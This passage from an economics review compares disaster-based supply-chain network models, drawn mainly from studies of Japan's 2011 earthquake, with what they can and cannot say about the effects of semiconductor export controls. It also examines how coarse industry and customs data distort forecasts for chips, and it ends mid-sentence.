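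The estimated elasticity of substitution between a firm's purchased inputs and its own labour and capital was 0.60. A firm that has lost its machines cannot easily make up for them by buying more parts, so it orders fewer parts and its suppliers lose sales. The estimated elasticity between inputs from different suppliers was 1.18. When a supplier's trouble raises a firm's costs, the firm's customers switch to other sellers readily enough that its sales fall. If both elasticities had been exactly one, as in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the earthquake would not have changed any firm's sales relative to another's.

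With these elasticities, the model implies that the disaster lowered Japan's GDP growth by 0.47 percentage points in the following year. When Carvalho and colleagues removed every link between the disaster area and the rest of the country, the loss was 0.21 percentage points, so supply links more than doubled the damage in the model.

The model's 0.47 points are close to the actual fall in growth of 0.4 points. This is some evidence for the model, because the researchers fitted it to firms' sales and not to GDP, but other events in the Japanese economy that year also affected the actual figure. The 0.21 points fit the data less well, because the slump in the four prefectures accounts for only 0.1 points. The assumed 32.5% loss of capital may be too high an average for a full year in which firms were already making repairs, or rebuilding work may have raised the region's output. The ratio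 between the two results is probably more reliable than either of them, because a smaller assumed loss of capital would shrink both.

### The first six months at American factories

An elasticity of 1.18 between suppliers seems far too high, given that car plants stood idle for lack of a single part. Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2015), in *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks*, studied the same earthquake month by month and found much lower estimates. They examined the American subsidiaries of Japanese companies, for which goods from Japan made up 22% of input costs on average, compared with 1% for other firms.

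The researchers used confidential customs records to track each firm's daily imports. Monthly output figures did not exist for most of these firms, so the researchers estimated output from exports to Canada and Mexico, assuming that each firm sends a steady fraction of its output there. After the earthquake, the Japanese subsidiaries' imports of parts and materials fell sharply compared with those of other multinationals, and their output fell by about the same percentage with no delay.

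A matching fall in imports and output implies that the firms could hardly substitute at all. All imported inputs together made up about 35% of these firms' costs. Losing half of the imports would have lowered output by only about a fifth if the elasticity between imports and everything else had been one, and by half if it had been zero. This inference holds only if firms kept their workers and other domestic inputs roughly unchanged, because a firm that shrinks everything in proportion produces the same pattern whatever its elasticity. Boehm and colleagues found no significant change in the subsidiaries' workforce.

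Boehm and colleagues also estimated the elasticities directly by comparing the six months before the earthquake with the six months after. For the Japanese subsidiaries, the elasticity was 0.2 between Japanese materials and other materials, and 0.03 between all materials and the firm's labour and capital. For other American firms that bought from Japan, the elasticity between materials was higher, at 0.42 to 0.62. They suggest that the subsidiaries were so inflexible because they bought specialised parts from their own parent companies, but this cannot be the whole explanation, since firms with almost no such trade also had low elasticities.

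The car industry publishes production figures for each plant, which provide a check on the export measure. In May 2011, the American plants of Japanese carmakers produced 59% less than trend, while the export measure fell 53% for Japanese subsidiaries as a whole. Car production was back to normal by September. The subsidiaries' imports from countries other than Japan also fell. Elliott and Jackson's short-run calculation, with its fixed recipes, describes these months quite well.

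### Why the yearly estimate is higher

The choice between these elasticities greatly affects a forecast. Suppose a firm depends entirely on purchased inputs, one of which makes up a tenth of its costs, and it loses half of that input while the others stay the same. Its output falls by about 20% if the elasticity is 0.2, but by only about 6% if it is 1.18.

Time is probably the main reason for the difference. In a few months, a firm can do little except use up its stocks and wait, but within a year it can find another supplier, approve a different part or catch up on missed production. Carvalho and colleagues note that their yearly estimate lies between the quarterly ones and those of Peter and Ruane, who studied Indian factories over seven years and found elasticities between 4.7 and 8. The yearly elasticity is higher only if firms adjust in the later months, because averaging over a longer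 period would not raise it by itself. If a plant loses the same percentage of its imports and its output in the spring and then returns to normal, the two percentages also match over the full year.

The studies also measure different things. Carvalho and colleagues estimate how easily one supplier can replace another, including two that make the same product. A carmaker can switch steelmakers much more easily than it can replace steel with glass, so estimates for individual suppliers should be higher than estimates for broad categories of goods. Their sample includes every kind of Japanese firm, from builders to wholesalers, whereas Boehm and colleagues studied importers with long and specialised supply chains. Because of these differences, the estimates do not form a single curve over time that would give the elasticity for, say, month nine of a chip shortage.

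### Inputs that are hard to replace

An average elasticity hides large differences between parts. *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks* (Barrot and Sauvagnat, 2016) used 30 years of major natural disasters in the United States to identify which suppliers' troubles spread. Its supply links come from disclosures under US accounting rules, which require listed companies to name any customer that provides more than 10% of their sales.

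When a disaster hit one of a firm's suppliers, the firm's sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points on average. Its sales did not later rise above their usual level, so the missing sales seem to have been lost rather than delayed. The fall was significant only if the supplier made a specific input, meaning one the customer could not easily buy elsewhere. Barrot and Sauvagnat measured specificity by whether the supplier's goods were of a kind that trades on open markets, how much it spent on research and development, and how many patents it held. All three measures gave similar results.

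Other suppliers of the same customer also lost sales even though the disaster had not hit them, but again only if the supplier it did hit made specific inputs. In total, for each dollar of sales that suppliers lost, their customers lost $2.40 in sales. The loss of GDP would be smaller than this loss of sales.

The sample contains only listed companies and fairly important customers, and it places each supplier at its headquarters, where on average 60% of its employees work. Location errors would tend to hide an effect, so they are not a reason to doubt that one exists. If the pattern holds for chips, buyers of accelerators and high-bandwidth memory are especially vulnerable, because the makers of those chips spend heavily on research and have few or no rivals. The Japanese averages would then be too low for such chips. Carvalho and colleagues say that treating all suppliers as equally replaceable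 leaves out bottleneck firms.

### Simulating every firm in Japan

*Firm-level Simulation of Supply Chain Disruption Triggered by Actual and Predicted Earthquakes* (Inoue and Todo, 2018) uses the same credit agency's files to simulate 887,715 Japanese firms day by day on a supercomputer, with simple rules instead of estimated elasticities. Each firm orders enough of each input to meet the previous day's demand and gradually refill its stocks. It then produces as much as its surviving capacity, scarcest input and orders all allow. If it cannot fill every order, it rations its customers. The model has no prices, and a firm that loses a supplier cannot find a new one, though it can draw on its other suppliers in the same industry.

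Inoue and Todo tried 8,400 combinations of three model settings and kept the one that best matched Japan's monthly index of industrial production after the earthquake. In that version, firms hold an average of nine days of inventory. Damaged firms make no repairs for six days, then repair up to 2.5% of their remaining damage each day. The simulated loss over a year is 11.4 trillion yen, more than 18 times what the damaged firms alone would have lost if they had never made repairs. An ordinary input–output table gave a much smaller loss for the same damage because it does not account for factories stopping when a vital part is missing.

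A loss of 11.4 trillion yen is about 2.3% of Japan's GDP, roughly five times the estimate of Carvalho and colleagues for the same disaster. Part of the difference comes from the simulation's rigid rules, which allow no new suppliers. Another problem is that the target index covers manufacturing and mining, and Inoue and Todo scaled it up to the whole economy. They concede that the loss may be too high because these industries are especially vulnerable to supply disruptions. They could not see the earthquake's effect in the quarterly GDP figures. The lower estimate seems more plausible as a measure of lost GDP, but the simulation is more useful for studying the order and speed of events.

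The simulation is also very sensitive to the repair rate. Without repairs, almost the entire economy stops. A forecaster would therefore need to know how fast firms recover, but Inoue and Todo could estimate this only from the recovery that followed the earthquake.

*Establishment-level Simulation of Supply Chain Disruption* (Inoue, Okumura and colleagues, 2022) repeated the exercise with damage figures for individual plants and with power cuts, and raised the number of adjustable settings from three to eight. The average squared error fell from 15.4 to 3.2. Most of this improvement came from the better data, since a version with only three settings and the new plant-level damage had an error of 3.6. The gaps between simulated and actual output were still large within individual prefectures. A model can therefore match the national total closely and still put the losses in the wrong places,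 which is a serious weakness if the goal is to predict who bears them. Better data on the links might help, since *Disruption Risk Evaluation on a Large-scale Production Network with Establishments and Products* (Inoue and Todo, 2024) found that simulated shocks spread further between plants than between whole firms.

### Forecasts for the next earthquake

Economists calculated all of these losses after the earthquake. Both Japanese projects have also made forecasts for a great earthquake along the Nankai Trough, south of Japan's main island. Carvalho and colleagues looked at its Tokai section, which last ruptured in 1854 and is close to the country's industrial heartland. They defined five possible disaster areas as the places in the region where the chance of severe shaking within 30 years is above 50%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. They assumed that firms there would lose 32.5% of their capital,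 as in 2011.

The smallest area contains 27,812 firms, and the model predicts that such a disaster there would lower GDP growth by 0.48 points. The largest contains 95,640 firms, with a predicted loss of 2.17 points. The percentages are the chance of shaking at each place, not the chance that GDP growth will fall by these amounts.

Carvalho and colleagues attribute the larger losses to Tokai's position as a hub of manufacturing supply chains. However, scaling the 2011 loss by the number of firms in the area gives similar results. For the largest area, it gives 2.15 points, almost exactly the model's figure. For the smallest, it gives 0.63 points, which is more than the model predicts. The network seems to add little to these forecasts beyond a count of firms.

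Inoue and Todo simulated an earthquake along the trough with 12 times the direct damage of 2011 and found a total loss only 4.5 times as large, because a factory that has already stopped for lack of one part loses nothing more when a second part fails to arrive. Similarly, cutting off memory sales to a company that already cannot buy logic dies might add very little to that company's losses, although the memory makers would still lose the orders.

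These forecasts are conditional on an earthquake of a given size striking a given area, and no such earthquake has yet occurred to test them. The highest Tokai figure agrees with a 2003 Japanese government assessment, which put the maximum loss at 11 trillion yen, or 2.2% of GDP at the time, but both could be wrong. *Agent-Based Disruption Simulation on an Edge-Level Product-Annotated Supply Network* (2026) applies the pattern of shaking from 2011 to a recent map of the car industry's suppliers. In the simulation, the disruption reaches 1,253 firms outside the region where it starts, and Japan's carmakers stop only because their suppliers do. This scenario also has no actual outcome to compare it with.

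## How an export control differs from a natural disaster

The network models that economists tested on the Tōhoku earthquake start with factories that can no longer produce, whereas an export control only forbids some sales. They may still be useful, but a forecaster who treats the controlled goods as destroyed will make several errors, some overstating the economic effects and others understating them.

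### A forbidden link instead of a ruined factory

An earthquake that wrecks a plant reduces supply to all of its customers. If an export control stops the plant from selling to one country, the goods still exist, and customers elsewhere may end up with more of them. *How Vulnerable is India's Economy to Foreign Sanctions?* (Veetil, 2026) models this by holding capacity fixed and changing the supply links in a network, whereas disaster models usually send a shock through a fixed set of links.

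The model starts from a table showing what share of the inputs sold by each industry in each country goes to each customer. To represent a sanction, Veetil sets the shares going to the target country to zero and divides every remaining share by 1 − ψ, where ψ is the share that used to go to the target. A toolmaker that sold 20% of its output to the target and 40% to each of two other countries now sells 50% to each of the other two. Veetil then adds up the direct and indirect links in the old and new tables, much as the Leontief inverse does, and compares how much reaches the target.

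Redirection can have odd results. For example, if a country loses access to foreign coal, a foreign steelmaker may get more of that coal and ship the country more steel.

Veetil applied the model to India, using an OECD table for 2005, and cut off 3,555 foreign industries one at a time. India was most vulnerable to losing the oil and gas industries of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, followed by Australian coal and Chinese chemicals. The top ten industries accounted for about a third of India's total vulnerability. When Veetil cut off whole countries instead, China had the highest score, twice that of the Emirates.

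High-technology industries rank low in the index, but this is poor evidence that India could manage without foreign chips. The table is two decades old, and the model assumes Cobb–Douglas production, in which an input's importance depends only on how much is spent on it. The index also ranks threats without estimating how much GDP would fall.

The most worrying assumption in a chip forecast is that the sanctioning country sells all the forbidden chips elsewhere and loses nothing. This is nearly right when accelerators are scarce, as when Nvidia reassigned its stalled production slots for chips bound for China in March 2026. In a slump, the fab that makes the chips might stand partly idle. A disaster model makes the opposite mistake by counting the forbidden chips as lost to the whole world, so it predicts shortages in third countries where chips may be easier to get.

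### The exporter loses a customer and the target loses an input

Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, take a middle course. They cut all trade between two countries, in both directions, and assume that 10% of it evades the ban. They also assume that 30% of the remaining 90% finds no new partner, so 27% of the original trade disappears. In their model, prices stay fixed, and a producer that runs short of one input gets less use out of the others. They solve the model for each of the 3,160 pairs among 80 economies, using a table for 2022.

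Their results divide each country's loss into a part due to lost customers and a part due to missing inputs.

| Trade cut between | Loss, % of gross output | Part of the loss due to lost customers |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | US 0.56, China 1.37 | US 38%, China 60% |
| Taiwan and China | Taiwan 7.43, China 0.63 | Taiwan 68%, China 18% |
| Japan and China | Japan 2.57, China 0.89 | Japan 47%, China 40% |

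These figures cover all goods, so they are far larger than the effect of a chip control would be. The Taiwanese case is still instructive because Taiwan mostly sells inputs to China, so a break in trade leaves Taiwan short of customers and China short of parts. An earthquake model that starts from damaged suppliers would capture China's shortage of parts better than Taiwan's loss of customers.

The median country loses $2.70 of gross output for each dollar of inputs it can no longer buy, and $1.60 for each dollar of sales it loses. A one-way ban on exporting inputs should therefore hurt the target more than the exporter per dollar of banned trade, if both find it equally hard to replace that trade. Both would lose less GDP than gross output.

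Total losses rise almost in proportion to the assumed percentage, here 30%. But when Bhattathiripad and Veetil tried thirteen combinations of settings, the same country remained the bigger loser in at least 99% of pairs. The model therefore identifies the bigger loser more reliably than the size of the loss.

### Damage abroad per unit of damage at home

A government chooses where to strike, and it will presumably look for a cut that costs it little and its target a lot. Elliott and Jackson turn this into a measure of power:

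power of i over j = the highest ratio of (% of GDP lost in j) to (% of GDP lost in i) that i can achieve by restricting its own trade

In their example, the sender has 70 workers and the target has 50, and all earn the same wage. The sender makes a part that factories in both countries need. It cuts its exports of the part from 10 units to 9 and keeps its own factories fully supplied. This idles one worker in the sender country and five in the target, some of them at a local firm that supplies the affected factories. The sender loses 1/70 of its GDP and the target loses 5/50, or 1/10. The target's proportional loss is seven times as large, so the sender's power is 7. The target can retaliate only by buying less of the same part, which causes the same losses, so its power over the sender is 1/7.

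A country has this kind of power if it controls an industry that employs few people at home but supports a lot of work in the target country. Elliott and Jackson give China's rare-earth magnets as an example. American chip-design software looks similar, at least in the short run, because its makers' revenue is small compared with the value of the chips that engineers design with it.

For small cuts in a network without loops, Elliott and Jackson prove that the sender does the most damage per unit of cost by restricting just one of its industries. This no longer holds once a cut stops a flow entirely. Two complete cut-offs together can do more damage per unit of cost than either would alone, so a forecaster cannot always estimate the effects of a package of controls by adding up the effects of its parts.

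The measure gives the ratio between the two losses, not their size. It also assumes that every other country passes on shortages proportionally. If the target has time to choose which customers receive less, it can shift some of the damage back to the sender.

Controls are also harder to study than the natural experiment of 2011 because governments choose their targets. Bhattathiripad and Veetil collected 36 decisions to start restricting trade between 1998 and 2022, and in 32 of them the initiator was the side that would lose less in their model. The United States and China made 17 of these decisions, but they would lose less than almost any opponent, so their cases are weak evidence that initiators pick weaker targets. The other initiators also held the stronger position in all but three cases. Because earthquakes strike regardless of who would lose less, losses from them would tend to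 understate how unequal the losses from a control are.

### Buyers who stock up, and chips that last

Governments often give some warning of a control, or buyers guess that one is coming. Suppose a manufacturer uses 100 chips a month and learns that its supply will stop in three months. If it orders 150 a month until then, it will have 150 in reserve, enough for about six weeks. In the month after the ban, its purchases fall by 150 while its production does not fall. Trade figures would then exaggerate the initial damage to the buyer and hide some of the damage to the seller, whose sales rose before the ban.

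Elliott and Jackson expect inventories to run out quickly even if they go to the best possible uses. Advance warning of an export control may still be valuable, because a manufacturer can spend the extra months looking for another supplier. An economist who measured the response to a surprise earthquake would not see the effect of this extra time.

Durability makes a bigger difference for AI. A carmaker uses up a microcontroller with every car, but a data centre can run the same accelerator for years. Suppose a country has 100,000 accelerators and would have bought another 100,000 over the next year. If a ban stops all new purchases, the country's data centres keep working, and after a year they have half the accelerators they would have had. The loss starts near zero and grows, whereas the loss from an earthquake is greatest early and shrinks as firms recover. Chipmaking machines also last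 for years, but they need spare parts and servicing.

A network model that treats a year's purchases of accelerators as an ordinary input would wrongly predict a sudden stop in production. If it also assumes that buyers adapt within a year, it could miss most of the later loss.

### Controls that last for years

An export control leaves no damage to repair, but the target's firms would look for other suppliers, redesign their products or buy through smugglers. To forecast a control's effects, Inoue and Todo's simulation needs a rule for these substitutions in place of its rule for repairs. Otherwise, it might show a permanent control causing the same near-total collapse as a disaster whose damage is never repaired.

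*Agent-Based Disruption Simulation on an Edge-Level Product-Annotated Supply Network* compares two rules for choosing replacements after a major car-parts supplier fails. Under the looser rule, a firm can step in if its range of products overlaps with that of the failed supplier. Under the stricter rule, it must make the specific missing product, and the disruption is four to five times larger. In a network of this size, almost every firm shares some product with the failed supplier, so the looser rule makes the industry look much safer than it is.

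For chips, the stricter rule seems right in the short run. A company that makes ordinary memory cannot fill an order for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) the next month. After several years it might, so a model of a long control should let the set of possible suppliers grow. The forecaster also has to guess how long the control will last, which depends on politics. Four months after publishing the Diffusion Rule, the US government said it would not enforce it, while the core restrictions of October 2022 remain in place after several revisions.

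A damaged plant usually regains its old customers once it is repaired, but suppliers may not regain theirs after an export control is lifted if firms in the target country have found or built another source by then.

### Licences and the cost of getting one

An exporter that needs a licence can hire lawyers, apply and perhaps keep selling. *As the Door Closes* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats licensing rules as an increase in the fixed cost of exporting, which a firm must pay to enter a foreign market however much it sells there. Firms in the model differ in productivity, and each exports only if its profits abroad cover this cost. When the cost rises, the least productive exporters stop exporting.

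When less productive exporters leave, buyers are worse off because they have fewer varieties of goods to choose from, but better off because the remaining exporters are more productive on average. Supply links enlarge the loss of variety, because each firm's exit changes costs and demand for other firms, which may then leave too. Guo and colleagues show that theory alone cannot determine which effect is larger.

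The model's predictions were tested on China's restrictions on rare-earth exports between 2006 and 2014. From 2006, exporters had to qualify for a licence, for example by having exported at least 1,500 tons in 2004. Smuggling and weak enforcement undermined the rule, and prices hardly moved. In July 2010 the government cut the export quota for the rest of the year by 72%. Prices then more than doubled, and nearly tripled for some products, while the number of exporters fell and their average size grew. A forecaster who knew only that exports needed a licence could not have distinguished the period before the quota cut from the period after it.

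The evidence on how the effects spread is weaker. Exports fell in Chinese industries that relied more on mining products, by about 7% for each standard deviation of reliance, and rose in industries that supplied the mines. But Guo and colleagues measured reliance on all mining and quarrying, of which rare earths are a tiny part. The fall is also surprising, since restricting rare earth exports should leave more for Chinese manufacturers.

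The model suits industries with many exporters of different sizes, such as makers of components for chipmaking tools, where licensing costs could drive out the smaller firms. It is a poor fit for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which has only three producers. All three can afford the legal costs of licensing, and the exit of one would be a major event rather than a small change in variety.

Government forecasters can see from licence applications who wants to buy which chips, so they may know more about the affected links than any outside economist. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's more general argument that a state with authority over the centre of a network can both cut off adversaries and gather information from what passes through it.

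### How targets and third countries respond

Preparing for an earthquake does not affect the fault, but a government that prepares for an export control can reduce the control's power over its firms. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) model a dominant country that threatens to withhold inputs from foreign firms. Its power over a firm is the gap between what the firm earns with those inputs and what it earns without them. Other governments try to narrow this gap before any threat is made, by subsidising a domestic alternative or discouraging the use of the foreign product.

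This protection is expensive because it gives up economies of scale. Each government also ignores how its withdrawal harms other users of the shared system. In the simplest version of the model, every country breaks away completely, and all end up worse off than if nobody had used coercion or defended against it. The dominant country can do better by promising to limit its threats, since other countries then have less reason to leave.

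A small alternative can go a long way. Clayton and colleagues point out that controlling 95% of an input gives much more power than controlling 85%. A standard formula for goods with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ, shows why. If a buyer loses suppliers that received a share s of its spending on an input, the effective cost of the input rises by a factor of

(1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1))

With σ = 5, losing 95% of supply multiplies the cost by 2.1, while losing 85% multiplies it by 1.6. The multiplier falls much less, from 1.26 to 1.19, when the loss shrinks from 60% to 50%. A chokepoint that looks overwhelming in today's data could therefore weaken quickly if the target builds even a small industry of its own. A forecast that takes its supply links from a table compiled before the threat would overstate the damage, especially for the inputs that seem most critical.

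The theory concerns threats that a country uses to win concessions, so it fits the short-lived 2025 restriction on design software quite well. It fits less well when a government wants to keep frontier training out of a rival's reach permanently, because that government cannot offer access in return for restraint. The rival then has a strong reason to build alternatives, whatever they cost.

Third countries also choose how to respond. Morgan and Xia (2026), in *Bystander on the Fence*, model the sanctions on Russian oil as a game between the sanctioning coalition, Russia and a bystander that represents India and China together. They fitted the model to trade in 2021, before the main sanctions. The version in which the bystander strikes a deal with Russia came closest to what happened next, when India bought much more Russian oil at a discount. In that version, the sanctions reduced Russian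 welfare by 0.87%. The reduction could have reached 1.45% if the bystander had acted alone, and 2.15% if it had joined the coalition.

These percentages do not carry over to chips, because India and China mattered as alternative buyers of oil, while third countries matter to a chip control mainly as alternative sellers or as places to resell and rent out accelerators. But the range is still a reason for caution. The same sanctions on the same network could have had very different effects depending on what the Indian and Chinese governments decided, and an input–output table contains no information about such decisions.

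Some responses to a shock change the risk of a larger one. In the model in *The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2025), trading less with a rival makes war more likely, because both sides have less to lose and so less reason to compromise. Buying less from an earthquake zone does not make earthquakes more likely. In the paper's main estimate for the United States and China, accounting for the risk of war lowers the best American tariff on Chinese goods from 13% to 8%. These figures depend on a hypothetical war scenario and on the assumption that most disputes end peacefully. Export controls also reduce mutual dependence, so they might raise the risk of war too, and no supply-chain model would show this effect.

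### When a cut-off does resemble a disaster

Despite these differences, the earthquake evidence is still useful for studying export controls, because a factory whose parts fail to arrive has the same problem whether a tsunami or a licensing officer stopped them. In Elliott and Jackson's short-run model, a political decision that cuts off a car's only source of a chip halts production just as a fire would. If a cut-off is sudden and strictly enforced, the very low elasticities that Boehm and colleagues found in the six months after the earthquake are probably a better guide to the target's first losses than the higher yearly ones.

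This reply works only for inputs that buyers use up and cannot get elsewhere. A ban on selling HBM to an accelerator maker would qualify, since each new accelerator needs its own memory, but a ban on finished accelerators would not, because data centres can keep running the ones they already have. Stockpiles also delay the effect. If the accelerator maker has a six-month stock of memory, the period that resembles a disaster begins in the seventh month, and it may be mild if another supplier is ready by then.

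Unlike a supplier hit by a disaster, the exporter still has a working plant and can start looking for other customers at once. A forecaster could therefore use a disaster model to estimate the target's early losses, after allowing for inventories, but would need a model that includes redirected trade to estimate even the exporter's early losses.

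## What supply-chain data reveal about chips and what they hide

Disaster models and models of redirected trade both start from a map of who supplies what to whom. No complete map exists for chips, so forecasters must use partial ones.

| Source | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Input–output tables | The value of sales between whole industries, at home and abroad | Individual firms and products |
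| Customs records | The value of each type of good that crosses a border | Domestic sales, services and, in published figures, the firms' names |
| Tax records | Nearly all sales between firms in one country | Links between foreign firms |
| Credit-agency files, as in Japan | The main suppliers and customers of most domestic firms | The value of the sales and the plants involved |
| Commercial supplier lists | Links between large firms around the world | Most small firms and most sales values |
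| Company websites | Links that firms choose to publicise | All other links, and all sales values |

### Industry tables and customs codes

Input–output tables cover the whole economy, so they can reveal indirect links. A country that buys no chips from Taiwan may still depend on Taiwanese chips inside the electronics it imports from elsewhere. But the standard international table, published by the OECD, divides each economy into only 45 industries and groups chips with computers and other electronics.

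In *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain* (2023), Haramboure, Lalanne and colleagues built a version of the OECD table that separates semiconductors from other electronics. In 2018, China, South Korea and Taiwan accounted for about 60% of the value added in making chips. In six industries outside electronics, including machinery and motor vehicles, chips were about as important an input as primary energy. A general chip shortage would hurt different industries in different regions, because most Asian economies depended on chips mainly through electronics, while the United States and most of Europe depended on them much more through vehicles, machinery and other manufacturing.

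The new table still has only one semiconductor industry, which combines design, fabrication and packaging, so a forecaster could not use it to compare a control on packaging with a control on fabrication. It also combines all types of chip, although Haramboure and colleagues note that electronics makers use relatively more logic chips, while makers of machines and vehicles use more analogue chips and sensors.

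Customs records are more detailed. Memory chips and chipmaking machines have their own codes, and Haramboure and colleagues used such codes to show that production of both is even more concentrated than chip production as a whole. But the international code for processors and controllers covers both the microcontroller in a car window and the processor in an AI server. The records also track goods only from one border to the next. A memory stack may leave South Korea as memory, leave Taiwan as part of a processor and reach its final buyer inside a server, under a different code each time.

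### What happens when a table merges different chips

In the invented economy used earlier, carmakers spend 2 on microcontrollers to make cars worth 100, and data-service companies spend 20 on accelerators to provide services worth 60. Suppose that phone makers also spend 8 on memory to make phones worth 80 and, for simplicity, that accelerators need no memory. A table that merges the three types of chip shows one semiconductor industry with sales of 30.

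Suppose chips worth 2 go missing. In the merged table, the industry loses a fifteenth of its output whichever chips they are, so under the short-run rule all three groups of customers lose a fifteenth of theirs. But the missing chips could be all of the microcontrollers, a quarter of the memory or a tenth of the accelerators.

| Missing chips, worth 2 | Cars lost | Phones lost | Data services lost | Total |
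|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged table, any chip | 6.7 | 5.3 | 4 | 16 |
| Microcontrollers | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Memory | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Accelerators | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The merged forecast of the loss is too low for microcontrollers and memory and too high for accelerators. It also spreads the loss over three industries when only one bears it. Merging causes smaller errors in long-run forecasts of the total loss. Under Hulten's theorem, a small rise in costs worth 0.1 lowers GDP by about 0.1 whichever chip it affects, though the merged table would still assign the cost to the wrong buyers.

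Rabobank's *Network effects of a shock to the semiconductor industry* (2023) shows what coarse data can yield. The Dutch bank published it shortly after the Netherlands restricted exports of ASML's machines to China and China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. Because the OECD table has no separate semiconductor industry, Rabobank merged electronics, electrical equipment and machinery, which puts lithography machines in the same group as washing machines and tractors. It then ranked about 3,000 sectors by centrality, a score that is higher for sectors trading heavily with other high-scoring sectors. The American financial sector came first. The electronics sectors of Taiwan and South Korea ranked high relative to the size of their economies, and the Dutch one ranked about 600th.

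Rabobank concluded that the new restrictions would probably affect other parts of the economy. This seems right, but the ranking does not show how large the loss would be or who would bear it. The scores would also be the same for a ban on lithography machines, gallium or memory.

### How much accuracy the merging costs

Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the loss of economic predictability from aggregating firm-level production networks*, measured the error from grouping firms by industry in a real economy. They used records of almost all supply links in Hungary in 2019, covering 243,399 firms and 1.1 million links. On average, two firms in the same industry had only 23.5% of their purchases in common when grouped by supplier industry, and 19.3% of their sales when grouped by customer industry.

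The researchers then simulated the first months of the pandemic, using each firm's fall in employment between January and May 2020 as its loss of capacity. When the losses spread from firm to firm, total output fell by 11.5%. When the researchers merged the firms into 86 industries and reran the simulation, total output fell by 9.6%.

The researchers also generated 1,000 variations of the shock, each hitting different firms but removing the same amount of capacity from any given industry. The firm-level model estimated economy-wide losses of 10.5% to 15.3%, while the industry-level model estimated 9.6% every time. The industry-level model understated the loss by 19% on average and by 37% in the worst case. Errors for single industries were larger. The model overstated the average loss in one branch of finance by 150%, and its largest understatement, 59.5%, was in computers and electronics,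 the industry that includes chips.

The gaps between firm-level and industry-level losses remained when Diem and colleagues let firms replace any input with any other, so the simulation's rigid recipes do not fully explain them. The firm-level losses then ranged from 9.5% to 10.8%, and the industry-level loss was 5.5%. A Cobb–Douglas model with flexible prices also gave lower losses at the industry level than at the firm level, by 24% on average. This result is odd because Hulten's theorem implies that merging firms into industries should not change the total if the model weights firms by their actual sales. The gap probably arises because the model calculates each firm's importance from the network instead.

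All of these figures compare one simulation with another, so they do not prove that the firm-level forecasts are accurate. Hungary's GDP fell by 14.2% in the second quarter of 2020, which is within the range of the main simulations, but the simulations estimate total output, which is not the same as GDP. The evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that an industry table gives a single estimate even though the true loss depends on which firms the shock hits. This is a serious problem for forecasting the effects of chip controls, because they often name particular firms.

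### From firms to plants and products

Even firm-level data may be too coarse, because a large company can make many products in many places. Inoue and Todo combined the Japanese credit agency's files with a government census that lists the products of each plant. Their network covers 183,951 manufacturing plants and 2,396 product types.

Neither source records which plants trade with each other, so Inoue and Todo inferred the links. They assumed that a product requires an input if more than half of the plants making the product belong to firms with a supplier of that input. They then looked for the smallest set of supplying plants that would give each plant all its inputs, while keeping at least one link between any two firms known to trade. This reduced 18.9 million possible links to 919,982.

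In the simulations, shocks spread further when the model used actual products instead of industries, because fewer plants could replace a missing supplier. The shocks hardly spread when the model treated all products as identical. Treating every plant's product as unique made them spread further than using actual products did, but the increase was smaller than one might expect.

In the firm-level network, a failure in Tokyo spread further than a failure elsewhere, but the plant-level network showed no such difference. Many large companies have their headquarters in Tokyo and their factories in other regions. A list of chip companies by headquarters would similarly place the production of Nvidia's chips in California, although TSMC makes them in Taiwan.

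The inferred links between plants cannot be checked against actual ones because no record of those exists. Choosing the smallest set of suppliers also removes any spare ones, which may partly explain why shocks spread further between plants than between firms.

### Crossing the border

Firm-level records like Hungary's are confidential and cover only one country, but no country contains the whole chip supply chain. Tax records in Taiwan could show what TSMC buys from Taiwanese chemical companies, but not what ASML buys from German lens makers.

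In *Synthetic supply networks*, Ng, Mungo and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for confidential data by creating artificial networks from public data. Their program generates firms with realistic numbers of suppliers and customers, assigns a value to each link, and scales the values until they add up to the country's input–output table. A test network of 100,000 firms for Hungary matched most of its target statistics, but it had too few tightly knit groups of firms and too few pairs of firms that sell to each other. Such networks may help estimate how far a typical shock spreads, but they contain no real companies, so they cannot predict what happens when a government cuts off a particular chipmaker.

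Commercial lists of supplier–customer links name companies in many countries, but they rely heavily on what companies disclose to investors, so they cover large listed firms best. *Predicting the Financial Impact of Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a study of AI chip companies, uses 27,926 such links from the data company LSEG, which updates them at irregular intervals. The study also uses monthly trade figures for 25 customs codes related to semiconductors. These figures are more regular, but they don't show which companies in the LSEG data made the trades.

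Chakraborty, Reisch and colleagues (2024), in *Inequality in economic shock exposures across the global firm-level supply network*, used another commercial list, S&P Capital IQ, to measure how exposed countries are to one another. Their version for 2017 contains 230,970 firms and 660,701 links. They removed one firm at a time and reduced each customer's output by the fraction of its suppliers that had failed, then repeated this along the chain. The exposure of country d to country c is the average result:

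exposure of d to c = average, over all firms in c, of the share of d's output lost when that firm fails

If country c has two firms, and the failure of one reduces d's output by 75% while the failure of the other does not affect it, the exposure is 37.5%.

The most exposed fifth of the world's population bears about 90% of the total losses. Companies in rich countries cause much larger losses in poorer countries than the other way round. The number of links between two countries roughly indicates the losses at stake, but for the same average number of links per firm, losses can differ by a factor of up to 100, depending on where the links lead inside the country.

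The measure has a major weakness for chips because the list omits what the firms trade and how much. If an accelerator maker bought 90% of its memory from one company and 10% from another, losing either supplier would halve its output in the simulation. The same would happen if one supplier sold it memory and the other sold it office furniture. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and also that they could not fully validate their results. The average also covers random failures, whereas a chip control would target the few firms whose loss does the most damage. The researchers calculate the loss from each firm's failure before averaging, and those figures would be more useful for assessing a chip control.

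### Reading the chip industry's websites

Köse, Diem and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models*, mapped the chip industry from what companies write about themselves online. They proceeded as follows:

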